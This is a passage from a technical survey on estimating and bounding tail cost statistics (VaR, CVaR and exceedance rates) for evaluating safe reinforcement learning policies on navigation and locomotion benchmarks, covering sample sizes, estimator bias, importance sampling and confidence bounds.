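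| Hazards | Return | Episodes over budget | CVaR (α = 0.1) | VaR within budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 40.9 | yes |
| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | 116.2 | yes |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 82.3 | no |
| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 176.9 | no |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 397.2 | no |

All five policies fail the CVaR limit, but the first two pass the VaR limit. The one-hazard policy would have failed that too with one more episode over budget. The two-hazard policy passes more comfortably, with 94 percent of its episodes within budget, but its worst ten episodes have an average cost of 116.

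Those ten episodes have a total cost of 1,162. Six are over budget and the other four cost at most 25 each, so the six must average between 177 and 194. A sample of 100 episodes would fail the CVaR limit if one episode had a cost above 250, even if the other 99 had no cost.

The two statistics can also rank policies differently. The two-hazard policy has far fewer episodes over budget than the four-hazard policy, but a higher CVaR. The same is true of the 16-hazard policy compared with the 8-hazard policy. Which policy in each pair is safer depends on whether the harm comes from going over budget at all or increases with the size of the overrun.

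Each row comes from one training run, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of adding hazards. The two-hazard policy doesn't fit the trend and earned almost no return, perhaps only because its training run went badly. Another run would not change this policy's conflicting verdicts, though, because they come from the same 100 episodes.

Readers also have to check whether a paper uses "CVaR" in the usual sense. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the name for a limit on expected excess cost, which is the average amount by which episodes go over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero. For the two-hazard policy, the expected excess is between 9 and 10.2, because six episodes in 100 are over budget by roughly 150 to 170 each. A reader who mistook this figure for an ordinary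 CVaR would compare it with the budget of 25 and conclude that the policy passes easily.

### How α sets the difficulty

CVaR can only stay the same or rise as α gets smaller, because the average covers a smaller and more expensive group of episodes. A small maze in the ORAC study makes it possible to calculate the effect exactly. The agent can reach its goal by a long path with a fixed cost of 4, or by a short path past a place where a guard sometimes stands. The short path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, and the cost limit is 5. In one version the guard is present in 10 percent of episodes, so a policy that always takes the short path has a mean cost of 3.8 and the following tail:

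| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 |

The short path meets the CVaR limit only when α is 0.6 or more, but it meets the VaR limit down to α = 0.1. The researchers trained their agents at α = 0.05, where the short path fails both limits. They describe this setting as keeping cost within the limit in 95 percent of episodes, which is the VaR condition, although the agents use CVaR. At α = 0.1, the choice would matter in this maze because the short path meets the VaR limit but not the CVaR limit.

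CVaR is at most the mean cost divided by α, so it can be up to four times the mean at α = 0.25 and twice the mean at α = 0.5. At α = 0.9, it leaves out only the tenth of episodes with the lowest cost and can be at most 1.11 times the mean, so a test at that level is almost the same as a test of mean cost.

Jiang and colleagues used α = 0.9 when they compared their agent with WCSAC on StaticEnv, with a limit of 8. They call this version of WCSAC "almost risk-neutral" and say they chose it because it had the best reward and cost in their experiments, which is a fair way to choose a strong competitor. But at this level, any policy with a mean cost of 7.2 or less must pass the CVaR limit, and any policy with a mean above 8 must fail. The comparison gives some information about reward and average cost, but it barely tests whether either agent controls its worst episodes.

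A less extreme α can still be too lenient. On the 400-step version of PointGoal1, the ORAC agents trained at α = 0.5 had an average CVaR of 8.9 at that level, within their budget of 10, but 12.4 at α = 0.25. The study doesn't report CVaR at α = 0.1 for this task, but it must be at least 12.4, and it can't exceed 31 because the worst tenth of episodes can't have a larger total cost than the worst quarter that contains it.

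The right α depends on how often the user can tolerate a bad episode, and researchers should choose it before looking at the results. They can also use the same episode costs to calculate CVaR at several other values of α, without extra simulation, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser standard.

### What a report needs to state

Someone who wants to reproduce a tail figure, or compare it with another, needs to know:

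- the task and its software version, with any changes to the robot, the hazards or the simulated time per step
- the maximum episode length, the conditions that end an episode early and how long the episodes actually lasted
- whether cost is undiscounted, and the budget it has to meet
- whether the policy samples its actions or takes the mean
- which features of the layout change between episodes, which reset seeds the test used and whether all policies faced the same ones
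- which checkpoint the researchers tested and, if they selected it, which episodes they used to do so
- whether the figure is a VaR, a CVaR or an expected excess, with α in words, such as "the worst 10 percent of episodes"
- the number of evaluation episodes per policy, the formula for the estimate and whether it is a per-run or pooled figure
- the mean return, mean cost and exceedance rate from the same episodes, and preferably the full list of episode costs

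## How many evaluation episodes a tail estimate needs

The usual estimates of VaR and CVaR start by sorting the costs of n evaluation episodes from one policy from lowest to highest. The VaR estimate is the cost in position (1 − α)n, rounded up to a whole number, and the CVaR estimate is the average of the αn highest costs. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the VaR estimate is the 90th cost and the CVaR estimate is the average of the last ten. Tetteh and Fleming use this ten-episode average for every policy in their main results and list it among the study's limitations.

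When αn is not a whole number, a more general formula applies, which Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give as:

CVaR estimate = VaR estimate + (1/(αn)) × the sum of all amounts by which costs exceed the VaR estimate

Tomilin and colleagues run 128 episodes, so αn is 12.8. The formula then adds the 12 highest costs and 0.8 times the 13th highest, and divides the total by 12.8.

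Tied costs can make some CVaR formulas give estimates that are too low and others give estimates that are too high. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) adds up every cost at or above the VaR estimate and divides by αn, which works for the continuous distributions it assumes. But if a policy has a cost of 20 in all 100 episodes and α = 0.1, this formula gives a CVaR of 200 instead of 20.

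### The standard error

Another 100 episodes of the same policy would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over many such repeated tests. Sun and Hong (2010), in *Asymptotic representations for importance-sampling estimators...*, derive it for large samples of independent episodes. Write q for the true VaR, f(q) for the probability density of episode costs at q, and s for the standard deviation of the costs within the worst fraction α. Then:

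standard error of VaR = √(α(1 − α)/n) / f(q)

standard error of CVaR = √([s² + (1 − α)(CVaR − q)²] / (αn))

The CVaR formula divides by αn, the number of tail episodes, while the formula for an ordinary mean divides by n. Inside the square brackets, s² accounts for the spread of costs within the tail. The other term accounts for how the number of episodes with costs above q varies from one sample to the next.

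Suppose that costs above VaR follow an exponential distribution and exceed VaR by 50 on average. Then s is also 50, and at α = 0.1 the expression in square brackets is 2,500 + 0.9 × 2,500 = 4,750. With 100 episodes, the standard error is √(4,750/10), or about 22. Reducing it to 5 takes 4,750/(0.1 × 25) = 1,900 episodes.

If all the policy's costs follow this distribution, the mean excess over VaR is 50 at any α. The same policy can therefore show how the choice of α affects the error:

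| α | True CVaR | Tail episodes in 100 | Standard error of VaR, 100 episodes | Standard error of CVaR, 100 episodes | Standard error of CVaR, 1,000 episodes | Episodes for a CVaR standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 50 | 5 | 9 | 2.7 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 165 | 10 | 15 | 22 | 6.9 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 280 | 1 | 50 | 71 | 22 | 19,900 |

For 100 episodes at α = 0.01, the large-sample formulas are only a rough guide, because the CVaR estimate is then just the highest cost in the sample. An exact calculation gives a standard error of 64 instead of 71.

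At α = 0.1 and 100 episodes, the standard error for an exponential tail is about 44 percent of the mean excess over VaR. That error hardly matters for a navigation policy with a CVaR of 400 and a budget of 25. But the one Walker2d policy that exceeded the limit in Tetteh and Fleming's test of OQ-SAC had an estimated CVaR of 28.3, only 3.3 above the budget. That gap is less than one standard error if the policy's mean excess is more than about 8.

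In this example, VaR needs roughly half as many episodes as CVaR for the same precision, but this ratio isn't general because the standard error of VaR depends on how many episodes have costs near q. If few do, f(q) is small and the error is large. The formula doesn't apply if many episodes have exactly the same cost. For a test of VaR ≤ d, counting the episodes over budget is simpler. An exceedance rate r has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), which is 3 percentage points for a rate of 10 percent in 100 episodes. The one-hazard policy from Tetteh and Fleming's hazard-count test had exactly 10 percent of its episodes over budget, so another 100 episodes could easily have put the rate at 7 or 13 percent.

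### When the formula is too optimistic

In the table, dividing α by ten multiplies the required episodes by roughly ten, because the mean excess stays at 50. Real costs may become more spread out further into the tail, in which case the requirement grows faster. For costs with a finite variance, Prashanth and his co-authors prove an error bound that depends on α²n, so dividing α by ten could require up to a hundred times as many episodes.

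Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, show that when a distribution's tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, the error of a CVaR estimate from n episodes can shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Halving the error normally takes four times as many episodes, but it takes eight times as many in one case their theorem covers. Tail assumptions matter less for VaR. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, prove error bounds for VaR without restricting the tail, but need a restriction for CVaR.

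Episode costs on these benchmarks have finite variance because they are bounded. If each of 1,000 steps costs at most 1, no episode can cost more than 1,000. The error must therefore eventually shrink at the usual rate, but that may take far more than 100 episodes. Bartl and Tangpi (2023), in *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for the Plug-in Estimation of Risk Measures*, warn that sample sizes calculated from large-sample rates can be far too small.

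A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 200 and zero in the rest has a true CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1, twice the usual budget. About 61 percent of 100-episode tests of this policy would contain no costly episode. In those tests, the CVaR estimate and the standard error calculated from the same sample would both be zero, even if the formulas were applied correctly. Guarding against this requires a confidence bound that allows for costs the sample doesn't contain.

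### Why the estimate tends to be too low

The sample CVaR is also biased. Its average over many repeated tests is lower than the true CVaR, which favours a pass.

The bias follows from another way of writing CVaR, as the lowest value, over all numbers t, of t plus 1/α times the average amount by which costs exceed t. The expression reaches this value when t equals the true VaR. If the true VaR were known, putting it into the expression with the sampled costs would give an unbiased estimate. The usual estimate uses whichever t gives the lowest value for the sample, so it can never be higher than the unbiased estimate and is usually a little lower. Bartl and Tangpi use this argument to show that the bias also affects a wider family of risk measures.

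The 90-and-10 policy, whose true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, is an extreme case. If a sample of 100 episodes contains only seven costly ones, the worst ten include three that cost zero, and the estimate is 70. If the sample contains 13 costly episodes, the worst ten all cost 100 and the estimate is 100. The estimate can fall below the true value but can't exceed it, so it averages about 88.

The bias is usually much smaller for a smooth distribution. In the exponential example with 100 episodes, it is about −2 at α = 0.1, which is small compared with the standard error of 22. At α = 0.01 it is about −21. Running 1,000 episodes reduces the bias at α = 0.1 to about −0.2. Averaging estimates from several training runs doesn't reduce the bias, because each estimate is too low on average.

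### How often a test gives the wrong verdict

A standard error is hard to interpret when episode costs fall into two separate groups, one low and one high. Tetteh and Fleming found this pattern in a typical SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, while costs on PointButton1 were more spread out. For a policy with only two possible costs, one can calculate the chance of a wrong verdict exactly.

Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 with probability 0.04 and zero otherwise. Its mean cost is only 4, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 40, so it should fail a budget of 25. In a test of 100 episodes, each costly episode adds 10 to the CVaR estimate, up to a maximum of 100. The expected number of costly episodes is four, but the policy passes with two or fewer, which happens 23 percent of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the expected number is 40 and the policy passes with 25 or fewer, which happens only 0.7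 percent of the time.

The opposite error, failing a safe policy, is more common. If the probability of a costly episode is 0.02, the true CVaR is 20 and the policy should pass. It fails a 100-episode test if three or more episodes are costly, which happens 32 percent of the time. With 1,000 episodes it still fails 11 percent of the time, and reducing this to 5 percent takes about 2,000 episodes. The safe policy needs more episodes than the unsafe one because its CVaR is closer to the budget.

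The next table shows the same calculation for other tail fractions, with the probability of a costly episode adjusted so that the unsafe policy always has a CVaR of 40 and the safe policy a CVaR of 20.

| α | Probability of a costly episode (unsafe / safe) | Unsafe policy passes, 100 episodes | Unsafe policy passes, 1,000 episodes | Safe policy fails, 100 episodes | Safe policy fails, 1,000 episodes |
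|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 2.5% | under 0.01% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 23% | 0.7% | 32% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.004 / 0.002 | 67% | 24% | 18% | 32% |

At α = 0.01, a test of 1,000 episodes is about as reliable as a test of 100 episodes at α = 0.1, since both have ten tail episodes. With 100 episodes at α = 0.01, the tail is a single episode. The test passes any policy with no costly episode in the sample, and two thirds of the unsafe policies pass this way. The safe policy fails less often than with 1,000 episodes, but only because a sample this small often contains no costly episode.

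Requiring several policies to pass makes it less likely that unsafe policies are accepted but more likely that safe ones are rejected. If three training runs all produced the unsafe policy at α = 0.1, all three would pass a 100-episode test about 1 percent of the time. If all three runs produced the safe policy, at least one would fail 69 percent of the time.

### The price in simulator steps

Running 1,000 full evaluation episodes takes as many steps as a million-step training run, while 100 episodes take only a tenth as many. For a ten-million-step training run like those in OmniSafe's results, 1,000 episodes would add only 10% to the number of training steps. In the exponential example, a standard error of 5 would take 1.9 million evaluation steps at α = 0.1 and almost 20 million at α = 0.01.

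Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of three methods on eight tasks involves 74 trained policies. Testing each on 1,000 episodes would take up to 74 million steps, slightly more than the 72.5 million used to train them.

However, step counts overstate the compute and time that evaluation needs relative to training. An evaluation step doesn't update the neural networks, and independent episodes can run in parallel on as many processors as are available. Training is harder to parallelize because each update depends on earlier ones.

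A researcher could run 100 episodes for each policy, then add more only for those with estimates near the budget. They should fix the rule for adding episodes beforehand. Otherwise they might continue until the estimate drops below the budget and then stop, which would make a pass more likely than it should be.

### Drawing hard layouts more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes needed by drawing difficult layouts more often than they would normally occur. To correct for this, the researcher weights each episode by its normal probability divided by its new probability. The CVaR formula then multiplies each excess cost by its episode's weight and is otherwise unchanged.

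Suppose that the policy with a 4 percent chance of a cost of 100 incurs this cost whenever hazards surround the goal, and only then. If the researcher draws such a layout with probability 0.5 in each episode, about 50 of 100 episodes are costly, and each costly episode has a weight of 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. The CVaR estimate is still 40 on average, but its standard error falls from about 20 to 4. Ordinary sampling would need 2,400 episodes for the same precision.

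This calculation takes VaR from the weights of the high-cost episodes. Adding up the weights of the low-cost episodes until the total reaches 0.9 would be less reliable, because these episodes have a weight of 1.92 each and their total varies widely. In about a quarter of tests, the total would fall short of 0.9, and the VaR estimate would jump from 0 to 100 or not exist. Hong and colleagues report an earlier finding that working from the high-cost episodes sometimes gives a better estimate when the tail is small.

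Sun and Hong prove that importance sampling reduces the large-sample error of both VaR and CVaR estimates if every episode with a cost above VaR has a weight below 1. A single set of episodes can therefore be used to estimate both. Their proof also requires that the new sampling method can still produce every kind of costly episode.

In practice, the hard part is knowing which layouts are costly. Suppose some costly layouts don't have hazards around the goal. Each one sampled would have a weight of 1.92 and add 19 to the estimate, compared with 0.8 for a costly layout of the expected kind. Most tests would include none of these layouts and give too low an estimate, while a few would give one that is much too high.

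Several methods learn where to sample, so the researcher doesn't have to guess. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation*, use moderately bad outcomes, which are easier to find, to infer where the worst ones are likely to be. Their method can treat the system that produces the losses as a black box, but it needs the probability distribution of the system's random inputs. For a navigation task, those inputs would be the positions of the robot, the goal and every hazard.

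*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies a similar idea to simulated driving. It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the sampling distribution to produce more accidents. According to the paper, importance sampling becomes numerically unstable when there are many random inputs, and one of its remedies is to restrict what the search can vary. PointGoal1 has eight hazards, a vase, a goal and a robot, so the starting positions alone involve 22 coordinates.

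The starting layout also doesn't determine everything that happens in an episode, because the goal moves to a new random location each time the robot reaches it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the cross-entropy method to sequences of decisions, so in principle the method can cover random events during an episode as well as at the start.

### Searching for costly starting states

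In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used training records to find situations where an agent fails. An agent fails more often early in training, so the records contain many failures even if the final agent hardly ever fails. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure of the final agent, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

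They tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall, while the guided search found one after a median of 33 episodes. For the car, the median dropped from about 1,000 episodes to five.

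A list of failures helps with debugging, but you can't use it to determine whether a policy meets a percentile cost bound. Such a bound permits some bad episodes, so checking it requires knowing how often they occur and how much they cost. Averaging the costs of deliberately chosen layouts would greatly overstate the CVaR.

Uesato and colleagues therefore combined the predictor with importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. They drew starting conditions as usual but kept each with a probability that increased with its predicted risk, then weighted the results to compensate. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent reliability took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

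The method is attractive for Safety-Gymnasium partly because it doesn't need a formula for the probability of a layout. It only needs to draw many layouts quickly, and resetting the simulator takes little time compared with running 1,000 steps. To estimate CVaR, the network would have to predict how far the cost is likely to exceed VaR, not just whether the agent will fail. Uesato and his co-authors did not test this.

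The savings would probably be smaller at α = 0.1, where one episode in ten is already in the tail. There would also be far less data to learn from, since a million-step training run contains only about 1,000 full-length episodes.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the agent has developed a new kind of failure, the predictor may assign a low risk to the situations that cause it, and a limited test will often underestimate the failure rate. As a safeguard, the paper suggests running ordinary random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random results if they contain several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

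A simpler alternative is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This often worked much better than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions even though it could still fail under others.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

The last approach needs no special episodes. It fits a smooth curve to the high costs and calculates CVaR from the curve. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail and ξ = 0 gives the exponential distribution. If r is the share of episodes above u divided by α, then:

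CVaR ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ]

The threshold is lower than VaR, so the fit uses more episodes than the plain average does. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) explain in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* that a high threshold leaves few costs to fit, while a low one includes costs that may not follow the assumed curve. They derived a correction for the resulting bias and tested it on artificial heavy-tailed data at α = 0.002, with samples of 5,000 to 50,000.

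Their corrected estimate had a lower typical error than the plain average in almost every case. All the exceptions were at the smallest sample size, which has ten tail observations. A 100-episode test at α = 0.1 has the same number. Their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true CVaR about as often as they should in most cases, but for one distribution they contained it only 73 percent of the time, even with 50,000 observations.

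Fitting the tail may help little when the tail is lighter. For the earlier exponential example, the fit's standard error can be calculated by setting ξ = 0 in Troop and colleagues' variance formula. With 100 episodes and the upper half of the costs used for the fit, it is about 22 at α = 0.1, the same as for the plain average. The fit uses five times as many costs as the plain average at this level, but uncertainty in the estimated shape cancels the advantage. At α = 0.01, the fit's standard error is about 65, compared with 71 from the large-sample formula for the plain average.

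The assumptions also suit these benchmarks poorly. Troop et al.'s method requires independent, continuous and heavy-tailed losses, whereas episode costs are whole numbers with an upper limit. A fitted heavy tail has no upper limit, so it could give a CVaR above 1,000 for a task in which no episode can cost that much. It also can't represent a policy whose episodes all cost either 0 or 100. The fit is more plausible for spread-out costs like those on PointButton1, but a researcher should still check it against the highest recorded costs before relying on it.

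## Confidence bounds for deciding whether a policy passes

A policy with a true CVaR of 40 can produce an estimate of 20 in a 100-episode test, so an estimate within budget is weak evidence that the policy meets the budget. A safer rule uses a 95 percent upper confidence bound, a number calculated from the sample that is at or above the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated tests. The policy passes if this bound is within budget. It fails if the corresponding lower bound, which is at or below the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated tests, is over budget. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

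An undecided result usually means the test had too few episodes. Even a very safe policy will get one if the sample is small enough, so reporting the result as a fail would be misleading. But the policy hasn't passed either, and anyone who wants to deploy it needs more evidence first.

### Counting episodes over budget

Testing a VaR limit only requires counting the episodes that go over budget, because a policy meets the limit when its exceedance rate is at most α. Among n independent episodes, this count follows a binomial distribution. If k episodes go over budget, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the exceedance rate at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer such episodes only 5 percent of the time. The bound is valid for any n and any cost distribution.

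If no episode goes over budget, the policy passes when (1 − α)^n is at most 0.05. At α = 0.1, 28 episodes are just too few, since 0.9^28 is 0.052, but 29 are enough. At α = 0.01 it takes 299. With larger samples, the policy can pass despite a few expensive episodes:

| α | Episodes | Pass if over budget in at most | Undecided | Fail if over budget in at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0 | 1–6 | 7 |
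| 0.1 | 100 | 4 | 5–15 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 84 | 85–116 | 117 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 0 | 1–6 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 4 | 5–15 | 16 |

Policies that satisfy the bound often fail the smallest tests. A policy that goes over budget in 5 percent of episodes, half the permitted rate at α = 0.1, passes the 29-episode test 23 percent of the time and the 100-episode test 44 percent of the time. With 1,000 episodes, it almost always passes.

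In Tetteh and Fleming's hazard-count test, the policy with one hazard went over budget in 10 of 100 episodes, and the policy with two hazards did so in 6. Both have an estimated VaR within budget, but the exact test is inconclusive for both. The other three policies each went over budget in at least 37 episodes, so they fail both the exact test and the CVaR limit.

A common shortcut approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution and adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate. For six exceedances in 100 episodes, this gives an upper bound of 9.9 percent, which passes a 10 percent limit, while the exact bound of about 11.5 percent fails it. A policy with a true rate just above 10 percent would pass the shortcut test about 12 percent of the time, instead of at most 5 percent. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject this approximation in *CORE-RL* because it is unreliable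 for rates near 0 or 1, and a safe policy's exceedance rate should be near 0.

Their method uses the exact bound to test policies from an outside vendor when the buyer can send observations and receive actions but can't inspect the network. An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or goes over budget, so a robot that keeps falling over early can't pass. Since every over-budget episode is a failure, a pass also shows that VaR is within budget. With their example settings of 90 percent confidence and a maximum failure rate of 5 percent, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to pass. GS and colleagues also repeat the test with different amounts of sensor and actuator noise to find the conditions under which the policy remains reliable.

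The exact bound requires independent episodes, each with a newly drawn starting state and new noise.

Some methods use Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but looser bound on an average, instead of the exact test. With the version in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), a policy tested against a single limit at α = 0.1 would need 185 episodes, none over budget, to pass at 95 percent confidence, compared with 29 for the exact test.

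In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson method to policies trained to imitate recorded episodes. They pooled evaluation episodes from 15 velocity and navigation tasks and reported an exceedance rate of 0.224 for their own method and 0.627 for policies that imitated all the recordings. Both rates are far above 0.1. The pooled rates average over tasks, so they don't show which individual policies would pass. Haroon and Fleming also calculated bounds on mean cost for each task. Measured mean cost was within budget on 12 tasks, but the upper bound was within budget for every training seed on only 10.

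### Bounding CVaR with the largest possible cost

A count of over-budget episodes isn't enough to bound CVaR from above, because the bound has to allow for costs that the sample doesn't contain. It usually does this by using the largest possible episode cost, b, which is 1,000 for an episode of 1,000 steps that each cost at most 1.

*Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) gives an early bound of this kind. It assumes that costs have a continuous distribution with known lower and upper limits, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to the whole-number costs of these benchmarks. The margin it adds to the estimate is proportional to 1/√α, so moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 requires ten times as many episodes for the same margin.

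Brown's lower bound on CVaR had a worse dependence on α. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson) reports that Wang and Gao (2010) corrected this but still needed limits on both sides. A better lower bound mainly helps to show that a policy fails.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, removed the continuity assumption. Their upper bound also needs no lower limit on cost. Sort the n costs from lowest to highest as Z₁, …, Zₙ, and set Zₙ₊₁ = b. For 95 percent confidence, δ = 0.05. Then:

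ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

upper bound = b − (1/α) × the sum over i = 1, …, n of (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) × max(0, i/n − ε − (1 − α))

The formula is easier to follow in three steps:

1. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far a sample can differ from the true distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of episodes above any given cost is at most the observed share plus ε, for all costs at once.
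2. The worst distribution that satisfies this condition moves a share ε of episodes from the cheap end of the sample to the largest possible cost, b.
3. The upper bound is the CVaR of this worst-case distribution.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the bound. If ε is less than α, the bound is ε/α times b, plus (1 − ε/α) times the average of the worst α − ε fraction of the sample. Otherwise, the bound is b.

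For α = 0.1 and n = 100, ε is 0.122, so the worst-case distribution has about 12 episodes at a cost of 1,000. The worst tenth of the sample is only ten episodes, so the bound is 1,000 regardless of the observed costs. It takes 150 episodes for the bound to drop below 1,000.

With 1,000 episodes, ε is 0.0387, so the bound assigns a cost of 1,000 to about 39 of the 100 worst episodes. The bound is therefore 387 even if every observed episode has zero cost. Lowering it to a budget of 25 requires an ε of at most 0.0025, which takes about 240,000 zero-cost episodes, or 240 million simulator steps.

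*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the original paper's claim that the upper bound doesn't depend on the upper limit, b. The bound does depend on b, but not on the lower limit. This matters for safe RL because the original paper recommended the bound for variables that rarely reach a large upper limit, as is usually true of episode costs. The errata also confirms that the margin grows as 1/α, so moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.01 takes a hundred times as many episodes to keep the same margin. The bound was usually much tighter than Brown's in the original experiments, but that doesn't mean it is tight enough for a budget of 25 with costs up to 1,000.

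Recent planning methods use similar bounds. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies the DKW inequality to independent runs of a policy, but bounds the CVaR of the cost at each time step instead of the cost of the whole episode. It also divides the permitted error among the steps, so 1,000 steps require roughly three times as many runs for the same precision. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) counts a CVaR limit as met only if the estimate plus a margin is within it, and this margin also grows as 1/α.

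Showing that a policy fails is easier because the lower bound doesn't depend on b. This bound leaves out the highest fraction ε of the sampled costs and averages the next fraction α. With 100 episodes at α = 0.1, this is roughly the average of the 13th to 22nd highest costs. The two-hazard policy in Tetteh and Fleming's test had an estimated CVaR of 116, but only six of its episodes were over budget, so this bound can't show that the policy fails.

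### How few episodes can be enough

If every observed episode has zero cost, a binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound. After n such episodes, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability p of a nonzero cost is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At worst, every episode with a nonzero cost has a cost of 1,000, so CVaR is at most 1,000 × p/α.

With 100 zero-cost episodes, the upper bound is 0.0295 on p and 295 on CVaR. Showing that a policy meets a budget of 25 requires a bound on p of at most 0.0025, which takes 1,197 zero-cost episodes. The binomial bound shrinks roughly as 3/n when every episode has zero cost, whereas the DKW margin ε shrinks only as 1/√n because it is the same across the whole distribution.

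A test that assumes only that costs lie between 0 and 1,000 needs at least 1,197 episodes to show with 95 percent confidence that a policy meets a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1. To see why, consider a test that passes any policy with zero cost in 1,196 episodes. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in slightly more than 0.25 percent of episodes, and no cost in the rest, has a CVaR above 25. It would still have zero cost in all 1,196 episodes just over 5 percent of the time, so the test would pass it too often for 95 percent confidence. A 100-episode test therefore can't pass any policy at this limit without further assumptions, however good the results are.

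Mhammedi and colleagues have a bound that shrinks faster when CVaR is low. It replaces the full range of costs in the main error term with CVaR itself. For costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let r = ln(1/δ)/(αn). With probability at least 1 − 2δ:

CVaR − estimate ≤ max(√(2.4 × CVaR × r), 3r) + CVaR × (√(2r) + r/3)

CVaR appears on both sides of the inequality, so the bound is the largest CVaR that satisfies it. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.025. If all costs are zero, about 5,000 episodes are enough for the policy to pass with a budget of 25.

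Most policies have some costly episodes, and for them counting can still help. Suppose 2 percent of the observed episodes cost 100 and the rest cost zero, which gives an estimated CVaR of 20. Write p₀ for the true share of episodes above 0 and p₁₀₀ for the share above 100. An episode above 0 contributes at most 100 to the cost, and one above 100 contributes at most another 900. Therefore:

CVaR ≤ (100 × p₀ + 900 × p₁₀₀) / α

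A researcher can compute an exact 97.5 percent upper confidence bound on each of the two shares, so that both bounds hold at once with at least 95 percent confidence. With about 13,400 episodes, the result is within 25. The researcher has to choose the thresholds 0 and 100 before seeing the test data, for example from a small pilot sample.

| Method (α = 0.1, b = 1,000) | CVaR bound after 100 zero-cost episodes | CVaR bound after 1,000 zero-cost episodes | Episodes to pass if all cost zero | Episodes to pass if 2 percent cost 100 |
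|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 1,000 | 387 | 240,000 | 6 million |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 1,000 | 173 | 5,000 | 116,000 |
| Exact counts | 295 | 30 | 1,200 | 13,400 |

### What assumptions about the tail buy

If extremely high costs are rare enough, far fewer episodes are needed. A common assumption is that costs are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails fall off at least as fast as those of a bell curve with scale σ. The main error term in Mhammedi and colleagues' bound for this case is proportional to σ/(α√n), so halving σ reduces the required number of episodes to a quarter.

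Any cost between 0 and 1,000 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 500. If a researcher could justify σ = 50, the main term would need a hundredth of the episodes. But σ can be much larger than the standard deviation, and a small sample can't establish it. The earlier policy, with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 200, has a standard deviation of about 71, but its σ can't be lower than about 306. Most 100-episode tests of that policy would record only zero costs.

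Other results in this area are hard to turn into a test. The error bounds of Kolla and colleagues contain constants that depend on the probability density near the true VaR, which the tester doesn't know, and the bounds of Prashanth and colleagues contain similar unknown constants. These results show how quickly the error shrinks as n grows, but they don't give a number to compare with the budget.

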